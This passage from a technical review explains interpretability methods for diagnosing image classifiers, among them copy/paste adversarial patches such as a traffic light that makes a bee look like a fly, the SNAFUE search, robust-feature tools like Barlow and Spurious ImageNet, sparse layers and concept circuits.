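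The weights between a neuron and the classes show which answers the neuron supports, and so what to change in a picture. One neuron, which responded to water that is not blue, supported "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made ResNet-18 answer "clean room", but the other networks did not make this mistake. Mu and Andreas conclude that the blue-water mistake comes from a bias in the training data and the igloo mistake from a quirk of one network.

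The same method worked on text. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that linked the word "nobody" to contradiction in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They took a pair in which the first sentence described three women preparing a meal and the second read "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking," the model called it a contradiction, although the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the new claim.

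Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a second network to describe neurons in words, then looked for descriptions that joined dissimilar things. One neuron in an ImageNet classifier responded to both animals and vehicles. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into a picture with no animals or vehicles, the classifier labelled the result "amphibian". They present this as an animal class unrelated to the vehicle, but in ImageNet "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, so the classifier had probably confused two kinds of military transport. They made their examples from three source pictures, too few to show how often the mistake occurs.

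Searches that start from a neuron also cannot target a specific error. They find whichever odd associations the neuron has, so an engineer cannot use them to investigate a chosen question, such as what makes the model mistake a bee for a fly.

### The bee and the traffic light

Casper and colleagues used a generator to make patches, optimising each one for a chosen source and target class. For bees and flies, they left out the disguise terms and searched the resulting patches for anything that looked like a natural object. Several patches showed coloured balls. A traffic light has bright coloured circles, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence.

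To see whether a simpler tool would have suggested the traffic light, they generated images that maximised the network's score for "fly" alone, an approach inspired by the activation atlas. They found little in these that looked like a traffic light. The adversarial patches had also led them to paste a blue object into photographs of Indian elephants, which made the network answer "African elephant", but the images generated for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". In both cases, only the patches optimised on photographs of the source class had suggested the object.

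The 55% and 97% come from a single picture, and the other published examples are also the strongest ones. Casper and colleagues tried at most ten natural patches for each of the bee and elephant attacks. They pasted the chosen patch into 50 images of the source class, showed the six in which confidence in the target class rose most, and reported averages for only those six. The experiment shows that the weakness exists and that the description "coloured balls" was good enough to find a working object within ten attempts. It does not show how often adding a traffic light makes the model classify a bee as a fly. To test the description, an engineer could paste in other objects with coloured circles, as well as a traffic light with its lamps painted grey.

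The attempt to get traffic lights classified as flies went less well. Casper and colleagues pasted bees into photographs of traffic lights, but they do not claim that the results are truly adversarial. Labeling a picture that contains a bee as "fly" is a much smaller mistake than giving that label to a picture of a traffic light alone.

### Automating the search

A person has to spend time looking through patches and guessing at objects for every pair of classes. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the guessing with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is the list of activations that a picture produces in one layer of a network. The idea is that a natural photograph with an embedding similar to that of a successful synthetic patch may fool the network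 in the same way.

They applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each source and target class, the search runs as follows:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the image generator and keep the ten that fool the network most.
2. Pass these ten, and 265,457 natural pictures from several public collections, through the network. Record the activations of each in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
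3. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, as described below.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every natural picture and every synthetic patch. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their length.
5. Keep the 300 natural pictures most similar to any synthetic patch, leaving out those for which the target class is among the network's ten most confident answers.
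6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

Step 3 uses two sets of weights:

$$w_j=\max(0,\;1-\mathrm{cv}_j),\qquad h_i=\frac{\delta_i-\delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min}}$$

The weight $w_j$ applies to activation $j$. The activation's coefficient of variation, $\mathrm{cv}_j$, is its standard deviation across the ten synthetic patches divided by its mean. If all ten patches produce about the same value, the activation is probably part of what makes them work, and $w_j$ is close to 1. If the standard deviation exceeds the mean, $w_j$ is 0 and the activation has no effect on the search. The weight $h_i$ applies to synthetic patch $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the average rise in target confidence that the patch causes. The patch with the largest $\delta_i$ gets a weight of 1, and the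 patch with the smallest gets 0.

If the search follows these formulas literally, the only effect of $h_i$ is to discard the weakest patch. Multiplying a whole embedding by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so its cosine similarities stay the same. Nearly all of the weighting's effect therefore comes from $w_j$.

The embeddings greatly reduce the computing needed. Pasting every natural picture into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes. SNAFUE needs 15,000 runs to test its 300 candidates and about 61,000 to train the synthetic patches, though a training run takes more computing than a test. The embeddings of the natural pictures have to be computed only once. In a trial on 100 random pairs, varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference to the final result, so the search could use even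 less computing. Casper and colleagues suggest that the synthetic patches are redundant. If so, they may all point to the same weakness and miss others.

### How often natural patches work

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from the activation atlas, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from their own earlier work. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help. In most cases the patches had features similar to those that people had found, and some had new ones. So the search can replace a person's guesswork, at least for weaknesses that people had already found.

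The larger test paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, giving 5,000 pairs of similar classes. A patch's success rate was the share of patched images that the network put in the target class, minus the share it put there without the patch. The table gives the proportion of patches with a success rate of at least 50%, and includes a smaller test on unrelated classes.

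| Patches | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 natural patches, similar classes | 6.9% (3,451) |
| The best natural patch for each of the 5,000 pairs | about 19% (963) |
| Control: patches cut from photographs of the target class | 10.4% |
| All 1,000 natural patches, clothing to traffic | 0.1% (1) |

The control patches succeeded more often than SNAFUE's. Casper and colleagues cut them from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion as SNAFUE's candidates. Because these patches show part of the target, they ought to push the network towards the target class, but only about one in ten did so reliably. SNAFUE's patches had to pass a filter that removed candidates resembling the target class, and they still succeeded about two thirds as often. Judged by this control, an object that the network does not recognise as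 a printer can be nearly as good as part of a real printer at making it classify a photocopier as a printer.

Showing that the search finds better patches than chance would require comparing them with the best ten of 300 randomly chosen natural pictures, passed through the same filter and selected in the same way. The control does not make this comparison, so the 6.9% could partly reflect how easily the network confuses these classes. A patch also covers about 15% of the picture and may hide whatever distinguished the source class from the target. Unlike the random-noise squares in the activation atlas experiment, the control with target-class patches does not guard against this.

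In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural picture changed the answer on at least one source image. This criterion is easy to meet, since one success in 50 images would be enough.

The same weak standard makes the results for unrelated classes look better than they are. Casper and colleagues paired ten classes of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs, because they were interested in how a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect pedestrians. In 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one natural patch worked on some image. But only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on half of the images, while the synthetic patches usually worked on that many.

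Casper and colleagues give two possible reasons for this gap: SNAFUE may be bad at finding such pairs, or copy/paste attacks may rarely work between unrelated classes. If the second is right, a synthetic patch that makes a classifier label a cardigan as a fire engine probably depends on something that ordinary photographs do not contain, and engineers should be wary of any description of it. The test is also very different from a road-safety task, because an ImageNet classifier chooses one label for a whole picture and does not locate people.

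### Two kinds of fault

Some of the errors that SNAFUE found seem to come from biased data. Pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network answer "carton", presumably because photographs of cartons often have cats in them. Pasting young children onto a bicycle built for two made it answer "tricycle". In both cases, the network learned to associate an object with something that probably appears alongside it in the training pictures but is not part of it.

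Other errors seem to come from how the network represents images. It treated black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Photographs of fiddler crabs are unlikely to be full of red cars. More likely, the two produce similar activations in the last layers, so later calculations cannot tell them apart. Carter and colleagues had already found both kinds of error with the activation atlas. They suspected that noodles pushed a frying pan towards "wok" because the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks, while baseball stitching and shark's teeth seemed to share a feature.

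The repair depends on which of these is the cause. If cats are the problem, an engineer can add photographs of cartons without cats and of cats with other objects. If the network has merged two patterns, there may be no misleading group of photographs to correct, and the engineer needs examples that force the network to separate the patterns.

Casper and colleagues judged from the pictures which kind of error each one was, and a plausible judgment can be wrong. An engineer could check by counting the cats in the carton photographs, or by trying the same patch on other networks trained on the same data, as Mu and Andreas did. Some errors will still be hard to classify. For example, if killer whales are almost the only large black and white animals in the training set, the data also taught the network that black and white coloring is enough to identify a killer whale.

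### What the search misses

SNAFUE can find only features that are in its collection of natural pictures, and it sometimes misses those. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in a network and added to the collection the exact images that triggered four of them. The search put the right image among its ten final patches in only two of the four cases. Trojans are usually strong associations, so the search may do worse on faults that arise by accident. An empty result is therefore not evidence that a model is sound.

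The filter against the target class also lets through some patches that resemble that class. To make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, the search selected pictures of African elephants. These passed the filter because the network did not rank "Indian elephant" among its top ten answers for them, but they show a person only that the two kinds of elephant look alike.

Sometimes the patches work but nobody can say why. The ten patches that made the model mistake damselflies for dragonflies had little in common. For two dog breeds, the redbone and the vizsla, several patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these might have been the cause. A person who chooses the object for a copy/paste attack has already stated the suspected mistake. That advantage is lost when a program chooses the object, because someone still has to work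 out what the natural photograph shows about the model.

### Beyond pasted photographs

A later paper, *Adversarial Doodles* (2023), uses drawings instead of pasted photographs. Its attacks still work when a person redraws them by hand on the image, and it names the copy/paste work of Casper and colleagues as having the most similar goal. Redrawing tests an explanation in a similar way to pasting, because a hand-drawn copy will not preserve a fine pattern of pixels.

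In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) applied the idea to CLIP, which represents images and texts in one shared space. They looked for concepts that share a neuron. Switching off a neuron in CLIP is not very informative, because other neurons often hold the same information and compensate. They instead calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through the attention heads in later layers, which gather information from across the image. When they replaced all these contributions from one layer with their averages, ImageNet accuracy was 29.6%. It was 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' own activations, because the rest of the network partly compensated.

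Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and its contribution ran roughly along one direction $r$ in the space that images and texts share. That made it possible to describe the neuron in words, by approximating the direction as a weighted sum of a few texts:

$$r\approx\sum_j \gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's representation of the text $t_j$, and nearly all the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. The texts for one neuron described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to choose concepts accidentally linked to a wrong class, then generated many pictures containing them. These pictures fooled CLIP in various classification tasks.

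The method covers more concepts than a fixed collection of photographs and, unlike SNAFUE, starts with a description of the suspected weakness in words. But generated pictures are a weaker test than pasted photographs because the generator may add unrequested details. Pasting real photographs of the same concepts into real scenes would show whether the description identifies the weakness. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an engineer could run it on a newer vision-language model as easily as on CLIP.

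## Finding dataset biases with the features of robust models

Copy/paste attacks start from a particular mistake, such as a bee that the model labels as a fly. Engineers also need to know which features a model relies on when they don't yet suspect any mistake. Having people label every visible property of every training picture would be very expensive for ImageNet, and nobody may think to label the property that matters. Several research groups have instead used the neurons of robust models as ready-made detectors. Each neuron scores every photograph for some visual property, which a person can name by looking at a few high-scoring pictures.

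### Why robust models have readable features

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a robust model, solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the standard pixel attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

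In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a small mathematical example to show why adversarial training changes what a model learns. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each one alone is a poor predictor of the label. But the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time if $\eta\ge 3/\sqrt d$, so ordinary training favours these weak features.

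An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ moves the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so their average gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. This shift is too small to reverse the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $e$ has an accuracy of at most $19e$ under this attack, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy when attacked. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has 95% accuracy.

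Real networks also lose accuracy when they are made robust. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) used a standard ResNet-50 that classified 74.03% of ImageNet test images correctly and a robust one that classified 61.23% correctly.

In return, the robust model's workings are easier to see. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Attacking the robust networks with much larger changes than those used in training often produced pictures that looked like members of another class.

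Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that individual neurons in a robust model's last layer before the class scores were also interpretable. They started from a photograph or random noise and changed the pixels to maximise one neuron's activation. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually resembled the starting image or an abstract pattern. With a robust one, maximising a given neuron produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images.

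Earlier researchers got cleaner feature visualizations from ordinary networks by adding rules about what natural images look like. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network and which from the rules. Robust networks don't need such rules during visualization, but their training builds in a preference for visible patterns. The visualizations therefore show what the robust network learned, but may be less informative about a network trained in the ordinary way.

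The finding has limits. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about the human-like features of robust models rest mostly on visualisations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the gradients of image classifiers with an independent estimate of which pixel changes make a picture more typical of its dataset. The match improved with robustness up to an intermediate level, then got worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that the benefit does not carry over to some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

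A recent explanation involves superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In the small models studied in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training made the network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features had to share neurons. It is still unknown whether this makes large, real models easier to interpret.

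### Three views of a feature

A person has to work out what a neuron detects before using it as a detector. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a tool that shows each neuron in three ways.

The simplest way to see what a neuron responds to is to look at the few photographs that activate it most. These often have several things in common. In one example, the photographs all contained sky, water and ground, and any of the three might have activated the neuron.

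A heatmap can settle such cases. ResNet-50's last layer before the class scores has 2,048 numbers, each the average of a small grid of activations, with one activation for each area of the picture. To make the heatmap, Barlow scales the grid's values to between 0 and 1 and stretches the grid over the photograph. In the example, the heatmap covered the ground.

Some heatmaps are still ambiguous. For one neuron, they covered a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. Barlow's third view, a feature attack, uses the method of Engstrom and colleagues to raise the neuron's activation by gradient ascent on the pixels. Here it exaggerated the monkey's limbs and tail. Despite the name, a feature attack is not meant to cause a wrong answer. It also changes the image much more than a normal attack, with a limit of 500 on the total change, compared with 3 when the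 network was trained. The exaggerated picture is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it should help a person interpret the photographs and heatmaps.

### Barlow: features that go with mistakes

Barlow searches for visual properties that are unusually common among a model's mistakes. It needs the model under inspection, a robust ResNet-50 to supply the features, and a set of labelled pictures. Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training pictures, because there are about 1,300 for each class and only 50 in the validation set. The analysis of one class runs as follows:

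1. Group the pictures by their true class, to study purses that the model misses, or by the model's answer, to study other things that it calls purses.
2. Record whether the model under inspection gets each picture right.
3. Run the same pictures through the robust model and record its 2,048 features.
4. Calculate the mutual information between each feature and failure, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the model fails. Keep the 20 highest-scoring features.
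5. Train a decision tree on these features to predict failure. Each branching point asks whether one feature is above or below some value, and the tree has at most three levels, so that a person can remember the resulting rule.
6. Keep the tree's end groups, or leaves, in which errors are common enough, and show an engineer the three views of the features that define them.

Singla and colleagues describe a leaf by two numbers. If $S$ is the whole group of pictures and $C$ is the part of it in the leaf, then

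$$ER(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{pictures in }C},\qquad EC(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{errors in }S}$$

The error rate $ER$ measures how often the model fails in the leaf. The error coverage $EC$ is the share of all errors that occur in the leaf. A useful leaf has a high value for both, because a leaf with three pictures and three errors has an error rate of 100% but contains almost none of the model's errors.

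The purse class shows how this works. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the purses. The tree split the pictures on a single neuron, and all three views suggested that it responds to buckles. When its activation was below 0.3641, the error rate rose to 41.79%, and this leaf contained 64.09% of the errors. If the class has exactly 1,300 pictures, these figures correspond to the following counts:

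| | Pictures | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 |
| Weak buckle feature | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
| Strong buckle feature | 685 | 144 | 0.210 | 0.3591 |

So the model misses purses about twice as often when the buckle feature is weak. Precision and recall, the usual measures for a tree that predicts failure, would give it a score of zero. Fewer than half the pictures in either leaf are errors, so the tree predicts success for every purse. Singla and colleagues instead average the leaves' error rates, weighted by their error coverage:

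$$0.4179\times0.6409+0.210\times0.3591\approx0.3433$$

This is the error rate you would expect in the leaf of a randomly chosen mistake by the model. It is only 0.035 above the base rate of 0.3085, so the buckle accounts for a small part of the problem. The model recognised 58% of the purses with a weak buckle feature and missed 21% of the others. The tree's feature and cut-off were also fitted to the errors in these pictures, so the gap would probably be smaller in new ones.

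Grouping by the model's answer exposes the opposite kind of mistake. When the ResNet-50 answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.93% of the time, and this rose to 31.84% when a feature for dog collars was weak. The collar is a spurious feature, and Singla and colleagues suggest adding photographs of ridgebacks without collars. They call the purse's buckle an overemphasised feature instead, because it is part of many purses but the model gives it too much weight. They suggest hiding the buckle in some training pictures.

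For each of the 1,000 classes, they checked whether the most important leaf had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and contained more than 20% of the errors. With images grouped by true class and a single split, 59.6% of classes met both conditions for the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 97.7% for the robust network that supplied the features. Features may explain the mistakes of the network they come from better than those of another network. The robust network also makes more mistakes, which could account for some of the difference.

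### Salient ImageNet: features behind correct answers

Barlow can miss a bias that rarely causes errors in the available pictures. Suppose a model recognises ducks by the water around them, and every duck in the dataset is on water. The model makes no mistakes, so the water feature has no mutual information with failure. Singla and Feizi built *Salient ImageNet* to cover such cases, choosing features by their contribution to the class score, without using errors.

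For each class $i$, they took the training pictures that the robust model assigned to that class and calculated

$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\;w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ on those pictures, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. A neuron scores highly if it is usually active for the class and also pushes the model towards it. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each of 232 classes, a selection that included the easiest and the hardest for several models. This gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature.

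Five crowd workers saw the three views of each feature and a description of the class, then decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, another object or the background. The majority chose another object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 pairs, and 93 classes had at least one such spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

The workers had judged each feature from only five pictures. Singla and Feizi applied each judgement to the 65 pictures of the class that activated the neuron most. To check this step, they asked workers whether the heatmaps highlighted the same property in the top five of the 65 as in the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said they did. The final dataset has 52,521 pictures, with heatmaps that mark core and spurious regions.

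With these regions, an engineer can test any classifier, including ordinary ones. Singla and Feizi added random noise to one kind of region at a time:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $m$ is the heatmap, so the noise is strongest where the feature is. They avoided blacking out the region because a model that wasn't trained on images with black patches may fail for that reason alone. At $\sigma=0.25$, a person can still see everything in the picture.

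The clearest result was for drakes (male ducks). An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of them. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature reduced accuracy more than noise on some core feature, by a margin of 20% or more. Most of Singla and Feizi's illustrated examples had an accuracy above 95%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

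The results are less clear when averaged over many classes. Four ordinary models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the models do not distinguish between the two, but noise might do similar harm wherever it falls. People also use a duck's surroundings as evidence, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model would classify an empty pond as a drake.

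### Spurious ImageNet: when the background is enough

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features that can make a model choose a class when the object is absent. They call such features harmful. Their best-known example is a bird feeder that classifiers label as a hummingbird.

They also changed how to find candidates. ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons in its last layer to serve 1,000 classes, so the same neuron often plays a part in several unrelated classes. The five strongest neurons for a class may also respond to much the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of neurons. For class $k$ they multiplied each activation $\phi(x)_j$ by its weight $w_{kj}$, which gives that neuron's contribution to the class score. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the contributions across the training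 pictures of the class. PCA finds directions $v_l$, at right angles to one another, along which the pictures differ most. The class score becomes a sum with one term for each direction:

$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l a_l(x),\qquad a_l(x)=s_l\;v_l\cdot\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

The vector $\psi_k(x)$ holds the contributions for image $x$, $\bar\psi_k$ is its average over the class, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Because the directions are orthogonal, they tend to pick out different groups of images. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to the 15% of training images that showed a feeder.

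To see what a direction stands for, the researchers began with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise $a_l$. Starting from grey shows whether this process produces a feeder without the bird, whereas a feature attack on a photograph of a hummingbird can only exaggerate what is already there. From the 128 directions with the most variation, they kept the ten whose generated images the model assigned to the class with the highest confidence. One researcher then inspected all 1,000 classes, at about 45 seconds each, and a second checked every feature the first had marked. The two agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

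Singla and Feizi's earlier method had missed the feeder for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala". To check that their different choice of robust model didn't explain this, Neuhaus and colleagues applied their PCA to the robust ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had used, and the feeder appeared among the top five directions for "hummingbird". Singla and Feizi's top five neurons for the class showed groups of pictures that were similar to one another, and none showed the feeder. Later work with Singla and Feizi's method listed 630 spurious features, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues did, but its looser standard included features that can't trigger the class alone.

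The strongest evidence comes from real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million pictures from a public collection by $a_l$ and looked for ones that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and plants as koalas, even when the picture contained another ImageNet class, such as a bee on the feeder. "Bird feeder" is an incomplete name for the feature, since many of the pictures the search returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers.

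The researchers used such photographs to build Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 pictures for each of 100 harmful features. A model's score is the chance that it assigns the class a higher probability for a real picture of the class than for a picture with only the spurious feature, so a perfect score is 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630, and large ordinary models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Models first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has a separate class for bird feeders, scored about 0.92.

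These scores show that the biases are not limited to one robust network. The scores don't measure how often a deployed model would make such a mistake, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a picture only if at least two of the four classifiers had misclassified it. This selection also makes the score unfairly low for those four classifiers. The researchers also propose a correction called SpuFix, which removes a spurious direction's positive contribution to the class score.

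### What a borrowed model cannot show

All three methods use a robust network to study other models. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that when the model under inspection is not robust, the features describe the data and not necessarily what that model computes. The non-robust model may ignore a feature that the robust one detects, and it may depend on something that the robust one has learned to ignore, such as the invisible but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

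The later studies address the first problem by testing their candidate features on ordinary models, one with noise and the other with real photographs. Neither test helps with the second problem, because a feature that nobody picks as a candidate is never tested. If the tests find no bias, they therefore show only that the model does not rely on the features that someone chose from the robust network.

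Barlow's splits are also only correlational, so they don't show that a missing feature causes the model's errors. Purses without buckles may be mostly cloth bags, or may appear more often in cluttered scenes, and either could explain why the model misses them. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and name causal tests as the next step. An engineer could start by editing the buckle out of some purse photographs and adding one to others, leaving everything else unchanged.

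### Reading the model's own features

Wong and colleagues had found a way to avoid borrowing features in 2021, by simplifying the network's last layer. In a ResNet-50, each class score depends on all 2,048 features, too many for a person to inspect. They kept the features and replaced the last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero. To train it, they added the elastic net penalty to the usual loss:

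$$\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac12\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\beta$ stands for the weights, $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\|\beta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. The $\|\beta\|_1$ penalty sets small weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ controls how many remain nonzero. With 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%.

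A person could not get the same benefit by reading the ten largest weights in the original layer. When Wong and colleagues let that layer use only those ten features per class, its accuracy was 58.46%, and with only the other features it was 55.22%. The sparse layer scored 69.78% with its top ten and 10.84% without them. Crowd workers could also predict the sparse layer's behaviour better. After seeing five of a class's features, but not its name, they correctly picked which of three pictures the model would score highest for that class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer, which is about the same as guessing.

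The sparse layer also helped to trace the model's mistakes. For more than 30% of its errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers said that the main feature behind the wrong answer was present in about 70% of misclassified images, compared with 17% for a random feature.

Wong and colleagues also studied a language model that had been retrained to stop treating mentions of religion and other identities as signs of a toxic comment. The sparse layer's features suggested that it now treated them as signs of a harmless one. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had caught, its label changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original model labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic. Checking the original was important because the sparse model is a slightly different classifier. The features of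 ordinary image networks remain hard to visualise, so Wong and colleagues used robust networks for their main illustrations.

### Removing parts of the picture

Vision transformers offer a simpler test. These networks cut a picture into square patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers for the later layers to process. They accept any number of tokens, so an engineer can leave one out without putting a black or noisy square in its place. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this for each of a picture's 196 tokens and recorded how far the model's confidence in the true class fell:

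$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

They then compared the influence of the tokens inside and outside the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object. One score divides the average influence of the outside tokens by that of the inside tokens, and the other does the same with the largest influence in each group. A score above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. They left out 11,221 pictures in which the box filled almost the whole frame.

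They tested three networks with the same architecture. One had learned from labelled images throughout. The other two had first learned without labels, one by matching the outputs of a teacher network (DINO) and the other by filling in hidden parts of images (MAE).

| Mean score | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence, pictures that all three models got right | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
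| Largest influence, same pictures | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Largest influence, pictures that at least one model got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On the pictures that all three models got right, DINO depended least on the surroundings, so the way a model is trained affects this dependence even when the architecture doesn't change. The method also found models relying on watermarks. For all three models, the correctly classified pictures with the highest largest-influence scores were from the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". "Space bar" was also one of the classes for which all five of Singla and Feizi's features were spurious.

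That agreement makes the finding more credible, but a high score does not always indicate a fault, as Kang and colleagues explain. The box for a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which a model can sensibly look at, and a ping-pong ball may fill only one token. Removing tokens one at a time can also hide a dependence. If a watermark covers two tokens and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. The method also does not identify the feature, so a person still has to look at the marked patches and guess.

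### Concept circuits

The newest methods trace features through the layers of the model being diagnosed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the features behind a vision transformer's predictions for seven ImageNet classes and manually selected one spurious feature per class to switch off. Five of the seven, including the feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus, match features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with a robust network. The researchers chose classes with known biases, so this confirms the earlier findings but doesn't test whether the method would discover new ones.

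*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searches for a small set of connections that can reproduce the model's answer for a class. It tests the effect of a connection directly by swapping activations between each picture and a corrupted copy that lacks the object.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious features automatically. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of each layer of a vision transformer. It has to do so through a list of 6,144 features, of which only a few can be active at a time, because such features tend to be easier to name than neurons. The transcoder's weights show how strongly a feature in one layer pushes a feature in a later layer:

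$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ describes what feature $s$ adds to layer $l$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ describes what activates feature $t$. Two features can have a large weight between them and never appear in the same picture, so the researchers multiply $w_{s\to t}$ by how often both are active. They call the resulting map of the model's concepts a concept circuit.

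They checked the map on 50 random ImageNet classes by fixing each class's ten most important concepts at their average values, so that those concepts no longer varied with the image.

| Accuracy | Unchanged | Ten random concepts fixed | Ten circuit concepts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The concepts in the circuit clearly matter for the models, though much less for DINO. Differences of a few points mean little here, since fixing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy.

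Chen, Li and Peng search for spurious concepts by finding those that push the model strongly towards a class but are rarely active in images of it. They use images from three datasets so that the result does not depend on the peculiarities of one. In the supervised transformer, this method found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". They illustrate only these two classes, and both biases were already known.

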